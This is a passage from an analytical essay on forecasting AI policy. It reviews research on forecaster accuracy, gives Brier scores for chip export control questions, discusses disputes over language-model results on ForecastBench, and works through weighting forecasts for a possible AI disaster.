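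The support for foxes is weak here. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the differences in accuracy, and one of 0.49 for about 24%. But the researchers identified foxes by asking people to place themselves on a five-point scale, a crude measure. The result for teams is a better sign that combining evidence helps. Team members shared articles and criticised one another's reasons, and the researchers assigned people to teams at random, so the result can't be explained by the most able people choosing to join. Team members may also have worked harder to avoid letting the others down, though.

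How often forecasters updated had the strongest relationship with accuracy, but that relationship disappeared when Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts. Frequent updaters therefore seem to have done well largely because their later forecasts used newer information. This suggests checking the official texts again several times before the deadline.

In one study that fp21 cites, just an hour of training modestly raised people's advantage over random guessing, from 36% to 41%. The training covered much of the procedure above, including base rates, averaging estimates and using statistical models where they exist.

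Neither Tetlock's study nor the tournament measured whether people had read official texts or modelled governments. The case for combining these two methods therefore depends on narrower comparisons, such as the one in which forecasts of US bills did best when they used both text and context. Most of the tournament's questions were also short, open for 109 days on average, so its results may not apply to a three-year question about a takeover of the AI labs.

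Keeping score helps show whose forecasts deserve more weight. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and the gap between the groups lasted for the rest of the two years. Officials may still ignore the results. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies that gathered about 190,000 forecasts and was more accurate than traditional reports. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited it. Of the 25 officials interviewed, 56% blamed a lack of interest in probabilities, so a forecaster should record the reasons for a forecast as well as the number.

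### How forecasters have done on AI policy

Few published scores exist for AI policy questions that resolved in 2025, and we found none for 2026. We calculated the Brier scores in the table from crowd forecasts in the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive.

| Question | Crowd's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands joins US chip controls (2023) | 12%, final | Yes | 0.77 |
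| Japan joins US chip controls (2023) | 51%, final | Yes | 0.24 |
| New US export controls on AI, applying broadly, May to December 2025 | 55% on 9 May | No | 0.30 |
| The same question | 5%, final | No | 0.0025 |
| Binding federal AI law before 2026 | 1% in June 2025 and at the end | No | 0.0001 |

The final score on export controls makes the forecasting look better than it was, because hardly any time was left for a new rule when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* closed. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows the crowd at 10% in December, down 45 points since 9 May, which gives the earlier figure of 55%. That May, the Commerce Department rescinded the Biden administration's rule on AI exports and said it would issue a replacement "in the future". A reader who expected the replacement in 2025 would have been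 wrong, because no qualifying rule took effect that year. The promise named an agency but had no deadline, so a forecaster should have given it a much lower likelihood ratio than the plan in the invented case.

The crowd did much better on the federal law, which it thought very unlikely from early on. Its worst forecast was about the Netherlands, where the government did something new. Four questions are too few to establish a pattern.

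We found no scores for language models on AI policy questions specifically. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested models on 464 general questions from Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the crowd but did significantly worse than expert forecasters. Later that year, Stadie, Kang and colleagues (2025), at the investment firm Bridgewater, reported that their system had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records, first identified as the top 2% in the intelligence tournament. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute made a broader claim in a publication titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

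Critics dispute what the test measures. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had beaten that price once he allowed for the number of tests. A model could score well on those questions by copying the market. Many questions about AI policy have no market to copy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many forecasters think models struggle with geopolitical questions where data are sparse.

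### When a crisis has no precedent

Suppose an AI system causes a disaster that kills thousands of people. All three of the forecaster's inputs become unreliable, because the base rate comes from ordinary years, officials wrote their plan before the disaster, and a leader who used to want cheap innovation may now mainly want to avoid blame. If the base rate for licensing could now be anywhere from 5% to 40%, a likelihood ratio of 4 gives a probability between 17% and 73%, and the likelihood ratio is itself doubtful.

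In *The Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, Bobby W. (2019) argues that intelligence analysts are good at extending trends but are "throwing darts" when they forecast a break from the norm. He cites a 1983 review of American intelligence failures that attributed the worst ones to a "prejudice toward continuity". Tetlock's finding that experts expected too much change can also be true, because predicting change too often leads to many small errors and always predicting continuity leads to a few very large ones.

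A forecaster might rely more on incentives in a crisis because some of them last longer than plans do. Leaders still want to stay in office, and companies still want to avoid losses. For example, the Policy Change Index missed China's 2008 stimulus, but someone who knew only that the Party depended on economic growth might well have expected heavy spending once the financial crisis hit. A model can also suggest actions that no official has yet put in writing.

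The argument against modelling governments as actors is that the forecaster has to guess which incentive will win. After an AI disaster, a government could stop development for fear of another accident, or speed it up under state control for fear of China. The CIA's analysts had a sensible list of Soviet goals in 1962 and still misjudged what Khrushchev would risk. Leaders may not know what they will do either. A senior analyst told Bobby W. that even sitting in on a foreign cabinet meeting wouldn't let him predict what that country would do.

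Old texts are also useful for identifying the powers a government already has, which it will probably use if it is in a hurry. The US government did this in 2026 when it applied export controls and a supply-chain designation to Anthropic. A forecaster could have found both powers in existing rules, but those rules would not have shown that the government would use them on an American AI developer.

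We think a forecaster should use incentives more to widen the list of possible actions than to decide which one is likely. Having people play the parties was the most accurate method in Green's experiments, and it could help to extend the list. Once officials start drafting emergency orders, the forecaster should give those drafts more weight than the old plan or the model.

Before any crisis, a forecaster can estimate the chance of a licence separately for a normal year and for a year with an AI disaster, then weight each estimate by how likely that kind of year is. Suppose the chance of a licence is 31% in a normal year, and there is a 15% chance of a disaster early enough in the year for the government to respond. If a disaster would raise the chance of a licence to 60%, the overall forecast is 0.85 × 31% + 0.15 × 60%, or about 35%. A forecaster who put the chance of a licence after a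 disaster at 90% would get 40% overall. One who expected the government to take over the labs instead, and put the chance of a licence at 20%, would get 29%. These two forecasters differ by only about 11 points beforehand, but would differ by 70 points once a disaster had happened.
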